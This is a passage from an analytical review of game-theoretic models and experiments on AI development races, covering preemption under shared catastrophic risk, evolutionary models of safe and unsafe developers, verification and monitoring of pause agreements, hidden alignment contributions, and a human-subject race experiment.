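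A lag therefore does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. It also gives firms a reason to want their own laboratories inspected. Fudenberg and Koh suggest "embedded evaluators", outsiders who follow a company's internal research, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An evaluator who reports internal progress promptly reduces the lag L, which makes a promise to pace more believable. Reports on capability are enough in this model because firms can contribute only by holding back on capability. They wouldn't reveal free riding on alignment spending.

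### When shared ruin doesn't deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two rivals, which he mainly takes to be the United States and China, each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of the technology, π the probability that it is aligned, D the loss to each side in a catastrophe, I the leader's cost of deployment, and S the follower's share of the benefits. The expected payoffs are

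leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), whatever the value of D.

With S = 0, π = 0.8, I = 10 and V = 40, the leader expects −18 and the follower −40 if D is 200. If D is 1,000, they expect −178 and −200. Leading is better by 22 in both cases, even though the leader expects a loss. Tan calls the range of V in which a player deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region". With these values of S, π and I, it runs from 12.5 to 62.5 when D is 200, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe widens the region but doesn't make players more cautious, because the lower end stays at 12.5.

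The result depends on what happens if a player waits. The follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys instead, at the same moment and with an equally dangerous system, so that waiting leaves the chance of ruin unchanged. Suppose the rival deploys only with probability q, and otherwise nobody deploys and both get 0. In the example, deploying is then better only if

22 > 0.2(1 − q)D.

A player deploys if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is above 45 percent when D = 200, or above 89 percent when D = 1,000. A larger catastrophe is again a stronger deterrent, except when q reaches 1. Tan makes a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to attack.

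He defends the assumption by saying that he models a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is a given. Abraham and colleagues model the moment before the race starts, when both sides can still choose restraint. Waiting may also not last in his race because, if deploying will become profitable at some later date, each side wants to deploy just before the other, which pushes the date earlier and earlier. The first deployment decides the outcome, so there is no later round in which to punish it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms advance gradually, and if one speeds up, its rival soon does too. The danger in their model also comes from the leading firm's position, so it disappears if both hold back.

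In Tan's model, a player has more reason to deploy first if it believes it is safer than its rival. A player that puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent gains an extra 0.1 × D by going first, where D is the size of the catastrophe. With D = 200, that gain is 20, more than the deployment cost of 10, so the player would deploy even if the technology had no value. In this case, a larger catastrophe speeds up the race.

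Tan expects little from voluntary pauses because they don't change the payoffs. He proposes making the leader liable for an additional loss of 2D, with the money set aside before deployment, or guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. If D = 200, as in his example, the liability would have to be 400 or the share about 44 percent. Either would prevent deployment until the expected benefit covered both players' losses. He concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the loss from a global catastrophe, so liability is more useful for disasters that people survive. Monitoring would help as long as it showed that a rival was far from deployment. Near the end of the race, it could prompt a lab that was behind to rush out an unsafe system before losing for good.

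### Companies that copy what works

Neither model explains how labs would settle on one equilibrium instead of another. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use evolutionary game theory to study this in *To regulate or not*. Their simulated developers compete in pairs and copy one another much as the researchers do in LaCroix and Mohseni's model.

A race takes W rounds of safe development. A Safe developer pays a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1. An Unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed s, so it finishes in W/s rounds. In every round the two developers divide a market worth b in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a prize B. A developer that has been unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p. Unsafe work also has a chance of being discovered in each round, and a developer who is found out earns nothing from the market that round.

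In a short race, the prize is so large compared with the market that only the prize matters. Two Safe developers share it after W rounds. Two Unsafe ones share it sooner, so their average payoff per round is s times as high, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. Safe development is better for the pair if 1 > s(1 − p), which gives

p > 1 − 1/s.

An Unsafe developer that meets a Safe one takes the whole prize and leaves the other with almost nothing. Measured in units of what each of two Safe developers gets, Safe earns 1 against Safe and 0 against Unsafe, while Unsafe earns 2s(1 − p) and s(1 − p). Copying favours the behaviour that does better when both are equally common. Safe wins that comparison if 1 > 3s(1 − p), or

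p > 1 − 1/(3s).

In the zone of conflict between the two boundaries, the developers would be better off if they all developed safely, but copying leads them to unsafe development. With s = 1.5, the zone runs from 33 to 78 percent.

| Chance of ruin (p) | Both safe (R) | Unsafe against safe (T) | Safe against unsafe (S) | Both unsafe (P) | Game | Copying favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.2 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
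| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 90% | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | Stag hunt | Safe |

The zone of conflict is therefore a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 percent and a stag hunt from 67 to 78 percent, so reassurance about a rival could help only in the stag hunt.

Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should first find out which zone an industry is in. When the risk of ruin is below 33 percent, enforcing safety would reduce the developers' average payoff. The model defines social welfare as that average, which leaves out users and bystanders, so the claim that a one-in-five chance of ruin is worth taking applies only to the developers. The zone of conflict widens with more competitors, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins. With five developers, the zone extends from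 33 to 94 percent.

### Retaliation that comes too late

The model includes a conditional cooperator, which starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move. Including it doesn't change the boundaries in a short race, because one unanswered round puts an Unsafe rival ahead and the conditional cooperator then speeds up too late to share the prize. This lag problem is less severe in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a late response still reduces what the cheater earns.

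The chance of being found out doesn't matter in a short race either, because an Unsafe developer that is found out loses its market income but keeps its claim to the prize. The boundaries don't move even when the loss of income lasts for many rounds. Being found out would matter only if it put the prize at risk.

In a very long race, the market matters more than the prize, and retaliation works. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of being found out, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group if the risk is below 50 percent, but copying favours conditional cooperators over Unsafe developers from 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, the developers are therefore more careful than their joint interest requires. Han and colleagues infer that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, but this again depends on counting only the developers' interests.

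In the model so far, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, so safety is a private precaution and not a public good. Han and colleagues also test a version in which the disaster destroys some or all of a safe rival's payoff. In a short race the boundaries stay the same, which they present as evidence that the results are robust. But a safe developer that has lost the prize has hardly anything left in this model for a disaster to destroy, so the test is weak evidence about a catastrophe that would destroy things people value apart from the race. In a long race, where a safe developer has something to lose, a shared disaster makes unsafe development more common, because a developer's own care no longer protects it from a disaster its rival causes.

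### Agreements before the race

If retaliation during a short race comes too late, developers can set their conditions in advance. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), each pair of developers can agree to be safe before the race starts. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. A developer can sign and keep its word, sign and cheat, or refuse to sign and be either safe or unsafe. A fifth type signs, keeps its word and punishes a partner that cheats.

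Punishment slows down an unsafe developer. In one example, the unsafe developer's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while the punisher's falls by only 0.3. In another version, an outside institution punishes developers that sign a promise to develop safely and then break it. Developers that sign and keep the promise can also protect themselves by developing unsafely against anyone that refuses to sign. Because their safety depends on the other developer's promise, they don't have to wait for the first breach before responding.

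Han and colleagues compare voluntary agreements with a system that punishes all unsafe development, whether or not the developer promised anything. If punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, that system also suppresses unsafe development at low risk, where speed would benefit both developers. With voluntary agreements, developers at low risk mostly refuse to sign and openly go fast, and nobody punishes them. In the lower part of the zone of conflict, developers that sign and punish become the most common, and there is less unsafe development than with punishment alone. At high risk, most developers are safe without signing. The scheme's main attraction is that a regulator would get these results without first measuring the risk, which is hardest to do while a new technology is still easy to control.

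The scheme needs strong penalties. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some developers sign the agreement and then cheat. It isn't obvious how one company could slow a rival's research by two thirds. The authors suggest damage to the cheat's public reputation, but the damage would have to be very serious to have that effect. Punishers also need to know that a partner has broken the agreement. The model covers only agreements between two developers, with larger ones left for later work.

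### Developers with many rivals and developers with few

In the original model, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in networks, where each races only against its neighbours. On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the results hardly change. In a scale-free network, where a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few, unsafe development becomes much less common at almost every combination of speed and risk, in both short and long races. The effect is stronger when a developer's rivals also tend to compete with one another.

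Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few participants. Their simulations use populations of between 100 and 1,024 developers that differ only in how many rivals they have, not in money or skill. The result may apply to the many firms that build products with AI, some of which compete in several markets at once. It is harder to apply to a handful of leading labs that all compete with one another, because that arrangement is much closer to the original model, in which the zone of conflict is widest.

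## What changes when alignment contributions are hidden

Conditional cooperation works only if labs notice when one of them stops contributing. Outsiders can test a lab's product but can't easily see how much the lab spent on alignment. Game designers often copy this by publishing capability scores and keeping alignment figures secret. Whether the secrecy has any effect depends on the other rules of the game.

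### Two cases where secrecy has no effect

In a single round where all the labs choose at the same time, hiding contributions doesn't affect the choices of players who care only about their payoffs, because each lab chooses before it could learn what the others did. Players might choose differently if they expect to feel pride or embarrassment when contributions are announced. Secrecy also matters when labs choose in turn or play again, because they could otherwise respond to each other's contributions.

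Rivals can also work out a hidden alignment contribution by subtraction. If every lab has 100 units to divide between capability and alignment, a lab with a capability score of 70 must have put 30 into alignment. To hide the contribution, a designer has to add a third use for the units, conceal the size of the budgets, or let luck affect the scores. The table below shows what rivals can work out from a score of 70 in each case.

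| Rule | Possible alignment contribution |
|---|---|
| 100 units, two uses, no luck | Exactly 30 |
| A third use, such as serving customers | 0 to 30 |
| A secret budget of between 80 and 120 units | 10 to 50 |
| Luck that adds or subtracts up to 20 points | 10 to 50 |

None of these rules hides everything. With a third use, a score of 95 still shows that alignment got at most 5 units. Labs also need a reason to keep spending on the third use. In Gan's model of racing labs, serving customers earns them nothing, so labs free to choose would stop doing it, and their rivals could again work out alignment contributions by subtraction. Luck hides less as the game goes on. If a lab divides its units the same way for 16 rounds and its luck varies independently from round to round, its average score will usually be within 6 points of what it would be without luck.

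Payoffs can also reveal contributions. In the four-lab game, a contributor gets 1.6 if everyone contributes and 1.2 if one lab doesn't. A contributor that gets 1.2 knows that another lab kept its unit, but not which one. The grim trigger doesn't depend on which lab defected, so hiding individual contributions in this game leaves the condition for cooperation at δ ≥ 0.5. For hiding contributions to change that condition, the designer would have to hide payoffs as well.

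Labs can infer much less about each other's contributions when disasters are rare. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 percent a round when all four labs contribute and 4 percent when one of them free rides. The labs would get through ten rounds safely 82 percent of the time in the first case and 66 percent in the second, so ten rounds without a disaster are only weak evidence that all four are contributing.

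### How often someone has to discover free riding

Now suppose the labs see neither contributions nor payoffs, but someone discovers free riding with probability q in each round and tells everyone. There are no false alarms. As before, all the labs stop contributing for good once they learn that one has cheated.

A lab that always contributes gets 1.6/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight on the next round. A lab that free rides once gets 2.2 in that round. With probability q, the others find out and it gets 1 in every later round. With probability 1 − q, nobody finds out, and it can go back to contributing and get 1.6 a round. Contributing is at least as good if

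1.6/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.2 + δ[q + 1.6(1 − q)]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

1.6 ≥ 2.2 − 0.6δ − 0.6qδ,

which simplifies to

q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

This also rules out repeated free riding, because a lab that gets away with it once faces the same choice again in the next round.

| Weight on the next round (δ) | Detection needed in the basic game | Detection needed if a free rider also takes 0.1 from each rival |
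|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | Impossible |
| 0.57 | 75% | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 25% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 17% |

Patient labs can cooperate even if most free riding goes unnoticed, because a lab that keeps cheating will probably be caught eventually and has a lot to lose. At δ = 0.9, a detector that misses eight cheats out of nine is good enough. Labs need much better detection when the game may end soon. The value of 0.57 comes from the earlier example, with a 40 percent chance that someone wins the race within a year. Monitoring that supports cooperation early in a race may therefore fail near the end, even if it still works just as well.

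The right-hand column uses the racing version of the game, where a lone free rider gets 2.5. It gains 0.9 instead of 0.6, so the required probability is 1.5 times as high.

### False alarms

Labs that can't see contributions might look for indirect evidence, such as a sudden surge in a rival's capability. Suppose 80 percent of labs contribute, and a surge occurs at 20 percent of contributors and 60 percent of free riders. Out of 100 labs, 16 contributors and 12 free riders then have a surge. The probability that a lab with a surge is a free rider is

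12/(16 + 12) = 43 percent.

A surge is three times as common among free riders as among contributors, but most labs that have one are contributors because there are so many more of them. If labs don't change their behaviour and surges are independent, a lab with two surges in a row has a 69 percent chance of being a free rider, and a lab with three in a row has an 87 percent chance. But waiting for a third surge lets a free rider profit for three rounds.

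*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed what a cartel can lose by punishing its members by mistake. The members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price can fall either because a firm overproduced or because demand was weak. If the price drops below an agreed trigger price, all the firms go back to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the agreement.

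In equilibrium, no firm cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms fight them even though they all know nobody cheated, because forgiving a low price would give each firm a reason to overproduce next time. Green and Porter illustrate this with an industry in which the price has a 2.5 percent chance of setting off a ten-week price war in any normal week. The industry spends about a fifth of its time in price wars. They say these numbers are close to estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

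The same reasoning applies to the four labs. Let a be the chance of an alarm in a round when everyone contributes, and q the chance of one when a single lab free rides. An alarm ends cooperation for good. Let D be the value of cooperating over never cooperating. Each round of cooperation is worth an extra 0.6, and cooperation survives the round with probability 1 − a, so

D = 0.6 + δ(1 − a)D.

A free rider gains 0.6 now and raises the chance of losing D by q − a. Contributing is at least as good if 0.6 ≤ δ(q − a)D, which gives

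q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2a.

Each percentage point of false alarms requires two more points of detection, one because free riding adds less to the chance of an alarm, and one because labs have less to lose when a false alarm may soon end cooperation anyway.

Capability surges fail this test badly. If the labs treat a surge at any one of them as an alarm, a is 59 percent and q is 80 percent, so cooperation is impossible however patient they are. It is still impossible if the alarm requires two labs to surge in the same round. If it requires three, a falls to 2.7 percent and q to 6.6 percent, and cooperation is possible only if δ is at least 0.989.

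With a better detector, the labs can limit the damage by punishing for a fixed time, as the cartel does. If δ = 0.9, a = 5 percent and q = 40 percent, the shortest punishment that deters free riding is five rounds without contributions. Cooperation is then worth the equivalent of a steady 1.51 a round to each lab, compared with 1.41 under permanent punishment and 1.6 without false alarms. These losses occur even though no lab ever free rides. They may understate the problem, because a cartel recovers when a price war ends, but labs that stop alignment work for five rounds might not survive to resume it.

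The firms in Green and Porter's model have to punish everyone because a single market price doesn't show which firm cheated. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study collusion when prices are secret and each firm's sales are public. This is closer to a race in which alignment work is secret but each lab has a public score, so a referee can punish a particular lab. A fine of 1.5 for each surge would remove the gain from free riding, because free riders would lose 0.9 a round on average and contributors 0.3. If the referee shared the fines equally among the four labs, the fine would have to be 2, but contributors would break even on average.

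### Promises, costly signals and audits

Labs that can't see one another's contributions may still talk about them. Game theorists call messages cheap talk if sending them doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff or bind the sender. In the four-lab game, a lab gains 0.4 for every rival it persuades to contribute, whatever it plans to do itself. Free riders and contributors would therefore make the same promises, so the other labs have no reason to believe them.

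Promises can work in some stag hunts but not in others. In the two-lab weakest-link example, a lab that doesn't contribute gets 0 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by deceiving the rival and its promise to contribute is believable. In the stag hunt from the first section, a lab that rushes gets 5 if its rival holds back and 3 if its rival rushes too, so even a lab that intends to rush would promise restraint. *Racing to Ruin* reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and that Amodei agreed. Companies in a stag hunt could say this sincerely, but they would also have a reason to say it if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

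Cheap talk is also useful when only one lab needs to do a job, as under the best-shot rule. The labs can agree on who will do it, and a lab that volunteers has no reason to back out if it knows that no other lab will do it.

A costly signal is an action that only a lab with certain intentions would find worthwhile. In the same stag hunt, suppose a lab publicly gives up 2.5 before the game starts, perhaps by donating computing power. If it then rushed, it would get at most 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, but it could have had at least 3 by rushing without donating. The donation makes sense only if the lab plans to hold back and expects its rival to do the same, which would leave it with 3.5. The rival can work this out and hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma from the same section, no donation helps, because rushing would still be dominant.

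Other signals work because they are easier for contributors to send than for free riders. A lab with a productive alignment team can publish results with little extra work, whereas a free rider would have to do the research first. But these publications show only that the lab did some alignment work, not that it spent as much as it promised.

The effect of auditing hidden contributions depends on how often the referee audits and what happens afterwards. Suppose the referee audits one of the four labs at random in each round and announces what it actually contributed. Free riding then has a 25 percent chance of being exposed, which supports cooperation in the repeated game if δ is at least 0.8. In a single-round game, the same audit has no effect unless it comes with a penalty. Since free riding gains a lab 0.6, the fine would have to be at least 0.6/0.25 = 2.4, which is more than the 2.2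 that a lone free rider earns. If the free rider can't pay more than it has, the referee has to audit more often. Auditing two labs in each round lowers the necessary fine to 1.2.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that audits and fines increase investment in safety without costing the regulator extra money, but they reduce the profits from adopting AI and might slow its spread. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but they need funding. If regulators audit only alignment spending, labs can still race harder on capability, as in Gan's model.

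In a game, a referee can read the alignment figure off a form, but a real inspector would have to judge the quality of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to check that developers follow a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The technology for this is immature, so checks that started soon would probably require deep access, such as letting inspectors read the developers' code. Even then, following a bad safety case wouldn't make a system safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that a verification scheme is only as robust as its weakest part. For example, checks on publicly available AI systems would miss unsafe uses inside a company's own research.

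### What it would take to catch a secret advance

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much monitoring an agreement would need. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each country's contribution is its restraint, but either might secretly resume capability research. Inspectors uncover this at an average rate of m findings a month, with no false alarms.

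The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances and its rival doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If inspectors uncover a secret advance in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. If p is the chance of being caught in time, pausing is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p).

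This gives p = 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so inspectors have that long to detect a secret programme. If they detect such programmes at a rate of m per month, their chance of finding one in time is 1 − e^(−12m), which reaches 32 percent when m is about 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to uncover a secret programme.

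This much monitoring makes cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that figure to 10 percent would take six times the monitoring rate. In this example, monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m, so the higher rate would cost about 5.2, while the gain from cooperating instead of racing is only 1.5.

The countries also have less time to respond to a secret programme as the pause goes on. Their stock of computing power keeps growing, so a programme that starts later moves faster. The visible gap between them stays the same, but the follower could close it in less time.

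| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth, and both countries would rather race. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the country that discovers cheating takes two months to restart its own research, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

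Close rivals have even less time, since a follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original price no agreement is possible. This is discouraging for leading labs with similar resources, if they are willing to cheat and value a temporary lead as much as the countries in the model do.

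Detection is also useless if the injured party would rather not respond. Gan reworks the example with the catastrophe risks from his simulation, in which racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk. At first, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join such a dangerous race, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race safer, which makes the leader's threat to race believable. An agreement is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

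The countries can add alignment to the agreement by also promising to do equal amounts of safety research. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so they are willing to pay for more monitoring, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. But inspectors then have to check safety research as well as the pause, and the added promise extends the agreement only if it raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent. Gan suggests that the additional cost could be small if the same inspections cover both.

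He chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. He also acknowledges that false findings could make cooperation harder. The model's firmest result is that, if computing power keeps growing, an agreement needs better monitoring the longer it lasts.

### When a visible contribution discourages others

So far, better information has mostly helped cooperation, but it can hurt when one lab's contribution reduces the need for another's. Suppose contributions add up, and each lab wants the total to reach a certain level but has no reason to go beyond it. Lab B wants a total of 10 units and expects Lab A to contribute 5, so it contributes 5 itself. If A actually contributes 8, the total is 13. If B had seen A's contribution first, it would have added only 2, for a total of 10. Publicity helps when A contributes less than B expected. For example, if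 A contributes only 2, B adds 8 if it can see this, rather than 5.

Labs that expect others to see their contributions may also deliberately contribute less. Suppose A wants a total of 10 and B wants 8. If neither sees the other's choice before making its own, A contributes all 10 and B nothing. If A goes first and B can see its choice, A can contribute nothing and leave B to provide 8. A saves 10 units, and the total falls by 2. This illustrates Varian's result that moving in sequence can reduce total effort under the sum rule.

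A smaller total contribution isn't always a loss. Under the best-shot rule, labs that see another lab has already developed a good method can avoid duplicating the work. These effects don't arise in the four-lab game, because each contributed unit is worth 0.4 to every lab however many units the others have contributed.

*Racing to Ruin* finds a similar problem with restraint. Each of two firms advances a dangerous technology until it decides to stop for good, and its rival learns of this after a random delay. Some firms might be of a type that never stops. If news travels very slowly, racing forever is an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped couldn't expect its rival to follow soon enough. Faster news makes it safer for a firm to keep going until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait for this, neither stops early. So when firms trust each other only moderately,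 faster detection can destroy the equilibrium in which they stop early, and that equilibrium returns only once detection is very fast.

### What people do when they can see contributions

Experiments with ordinary public-goods games show how visibility affects behavior when participants aren't told they are running AI labs. Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, combined 71 published studies covering 122 versions of the game and 5,565 participants. In every game, groups of at least three people with equal budgets played together for a fixed number of rounds, chose at the same time without communicating, and earned real money. On average, a group had between five and six members, a game lasted 12 rounds, and a contributed unit paid each member 0.46, close to the 0.4 in the four-lab game.

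Participants contributed about 40 percent of their budgets on average. The experiments differed in what participants learned after each round.

| Information after each round | Effect on the share of the budget contributed |
|---|---|
| Each member's contribution | About 6 percentage points higher |
| The group's total contribution | No clear effect |
| Each member's earnings | About 12 percentage points lower |
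| One's own earnings | No clear effect |

These estimates adjust for group size and for how much a contributed unit paid each member. Without the second adjustment, the effect of showing contributions shrinks to between 3 and 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The effect of showing earnings is more reliable. In games where a contributed unit paid each member less than 0.7, nearly all of them, showing earnings reduced contributions by 17 to 18 points with or without that adjustment.

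In a public-goods game with equal budgets, anyone who knows every member's earnings can calculate every member's contribution, and vice versa. Showing earnings therefore gives players the same information as showing contributions, yet the two displays seem to push people in opposite directions. Perfectly rational players would respond to both in the same way. A designer can't assume that people will do the subtraction described at the start of this section, or that they will respond to the result as they would to a published figure.

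Fiala and Suetens offer several explanations for why showing earnings lowers contributions. People may copy the highest earner, who in these games always contributed the least. Seeing earnings may also focus their attention on money or make them notice how unequal the results are. Showing earnings had no effect on contributions in the first round, so people seem to react to the earnings they see rather than to knowing that others will see theirs.

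Most of the evidence comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Only about 13 versions of the public-goods game showed everyone's earnings. The results changed little when Fiala and Suetens left out studies designed to test feedback, which makes it less likely that selective publication explains them. They also found that showing earnings reduced cooperation across 18 studies of market games, where cooperation means colluding to keep profits high. But they cite one market experiment in which showing earnings increased collusion when participants could talk to one another, so the effect might differ in a game that allows negotiation.

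These public-goods experiments can't test whether a large visible contribution discourages others, because the value of one person's contribution doesn't depend on anyone else's, which is also true in the four-lab game. The market games come closer to testing this, because in some of them a firm does best to expand when its rivals hold back. Collusion was less common in those games. Even there, showing firms their rivals' total output seemed to increase cooperation, but this result didn't hold when the researchers removed the studies designed to test feedback.

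A race game that publishes capability and hides alignment resembles the experiments that showed earnings. Players' attention goes to the labs that are winning, and the labs that contributed get no credit. If people react as they did in those experiments, contributions could fall for reasons unrelated to whether labs can detect free riding. A designer could separate these effects by running the game with four displays: capability scores only, alignment contributions only, both, and neither.

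## Experiments with people and language models as labs

In the public-goods experiments of the previous section, people could free ride but had no lead to compete for. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested competition in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their participants raced in pairs for a prize, and the risks a player took could ruin only that player.

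### The rules of the race

Each participant plays a company that competes with one other company. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each company also earns points in every round.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, there is a 20 percent chance after each round that the race ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The company with the most steps then wins 100 points, or the two companies share them if they tie.

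Only a winner can suffer a setback, which wipes out all its points. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If the maximum is 60 percent, a company that wins after playing Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20 percent chance of losing all its points. If companies tie, each faces a risk based on its own moves. Both players can see each other's past moves, points, progress and accumulated risk.

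Holding back protects only the company that does it, so the experiment tests the temptation to race and not free riding.

### One Unsafe move is enough to win

In a race of exactly nine rounds, two companies that always play Safe each get 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them plays Unsafe once, it finishes half a step ahead and gets 110.4 points (8 from the Safe rounds, 2.4 from the Unsafe round and 100 from the prize), while its rival gets 8.6. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, the company that played Unsafe has a 6.7 percent chance of losing its points, so its expected score is about 103.

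| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Unsafe once against a Safe rival | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 |

Always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a company facing a Safe rival can play Unsafe once and win the whole prize at little risk. A company that always plays Safe against an Unsafe rival gets 5.4, so the races with a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent would be stag hunts if companies had to choose between always Safe and always Unsafe. Two Safe companies would then have no reason to change.

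The rival also has a strong reason to respond. Suppose the leader plays Unsafe only in round 1, and the maximum risk is 60 percent. A rival that plays Unsafe once in return ties and expects 56 points instead of 8.6. If it plays Unsafe twice, it wins and expects about 97. The leader can reason the same way. If they escalate until both play Unsafe in every round, each expects 27.

Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a company can expect more points from losing than from tying if the maximum risk, p, is above about 76 percent. A company that plays Safe in round 1 and Unsafe in every later round stays half a step behind this rival. It gets 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points for certain, because losers face no setback. If it had played Unsafe from the start, it would have tied and expected 68(1 − p) points. An Unsafe move by a company that is behind can therefore be the cautious choice, so the share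 of Unsafe moves isn't a simple measure of recklessness.

### What 338 people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paid them 2 pence per point, so the prize was worth £2. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions from round 2 onward.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. The first was that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The second was that people's attitude to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would influence how often they played Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent risk and 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent. The evolutionary model behind the game, in which companies copy successful strategies, predicts that Unsafe choices would fall from 98 to 2 percent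 between those risk levels at its main settings.

The researchers then added the races with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This is significantly higher than at the other two risk levels in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. The three versions ran at different times and attracted different people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the participants at 10 percent risk but 23 percent at 60 percent, so differences between the groups of participants may explain some of the difference in their choices.

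### How much weight the exploratory findings bear

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in how people played. The table compares their fullest exploratory regression with the one they registered in advance to test attitudes to risk. A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least as strong as the one observed if there were none.

| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Exploratory regression | Registered regression |
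|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Own last move was Unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Own first move was Unsafe | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | Not included |

If a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, a coefficient of 0.607 raises that to 65 percent, and one of −0.296 lowers it to 43 percent. Because the regressions let the effect of each factor depend on the others, the coefficient for the rival's last move applies to a player who has just played Safe in a nearly level race. The coefficient for race position applies when both companies have just played Safe.

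The rival's last move is the best-supported predictor of Unsafe play. Its coefficient is positive in every version of the analysis, and people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also tend to copy their opponents. But the coefficient is less than half as large in the registered regression, which allows some pairs to be more inclined towards Unsafe play than others.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker, although the study takes its title from that claim. The p-value of 0.048 rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out the player's first move. The direction of the effect also changes with the situation. If the player has just played Unsafe and the rival Safe, each step ahead makes another Unsafe move slightly more likely (a coefficient of 0.17). In a simpler regression with a single effect of race position for all situations, the coefficient is 0.065, indistinguishable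 from zero.

Even a reliable link wouldn't show that players were afraid of falling behind, because players who are behind might choose Unsafe just for the extra points. Unsafe earns 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival does, and a company that is sure to lose faces no setback.

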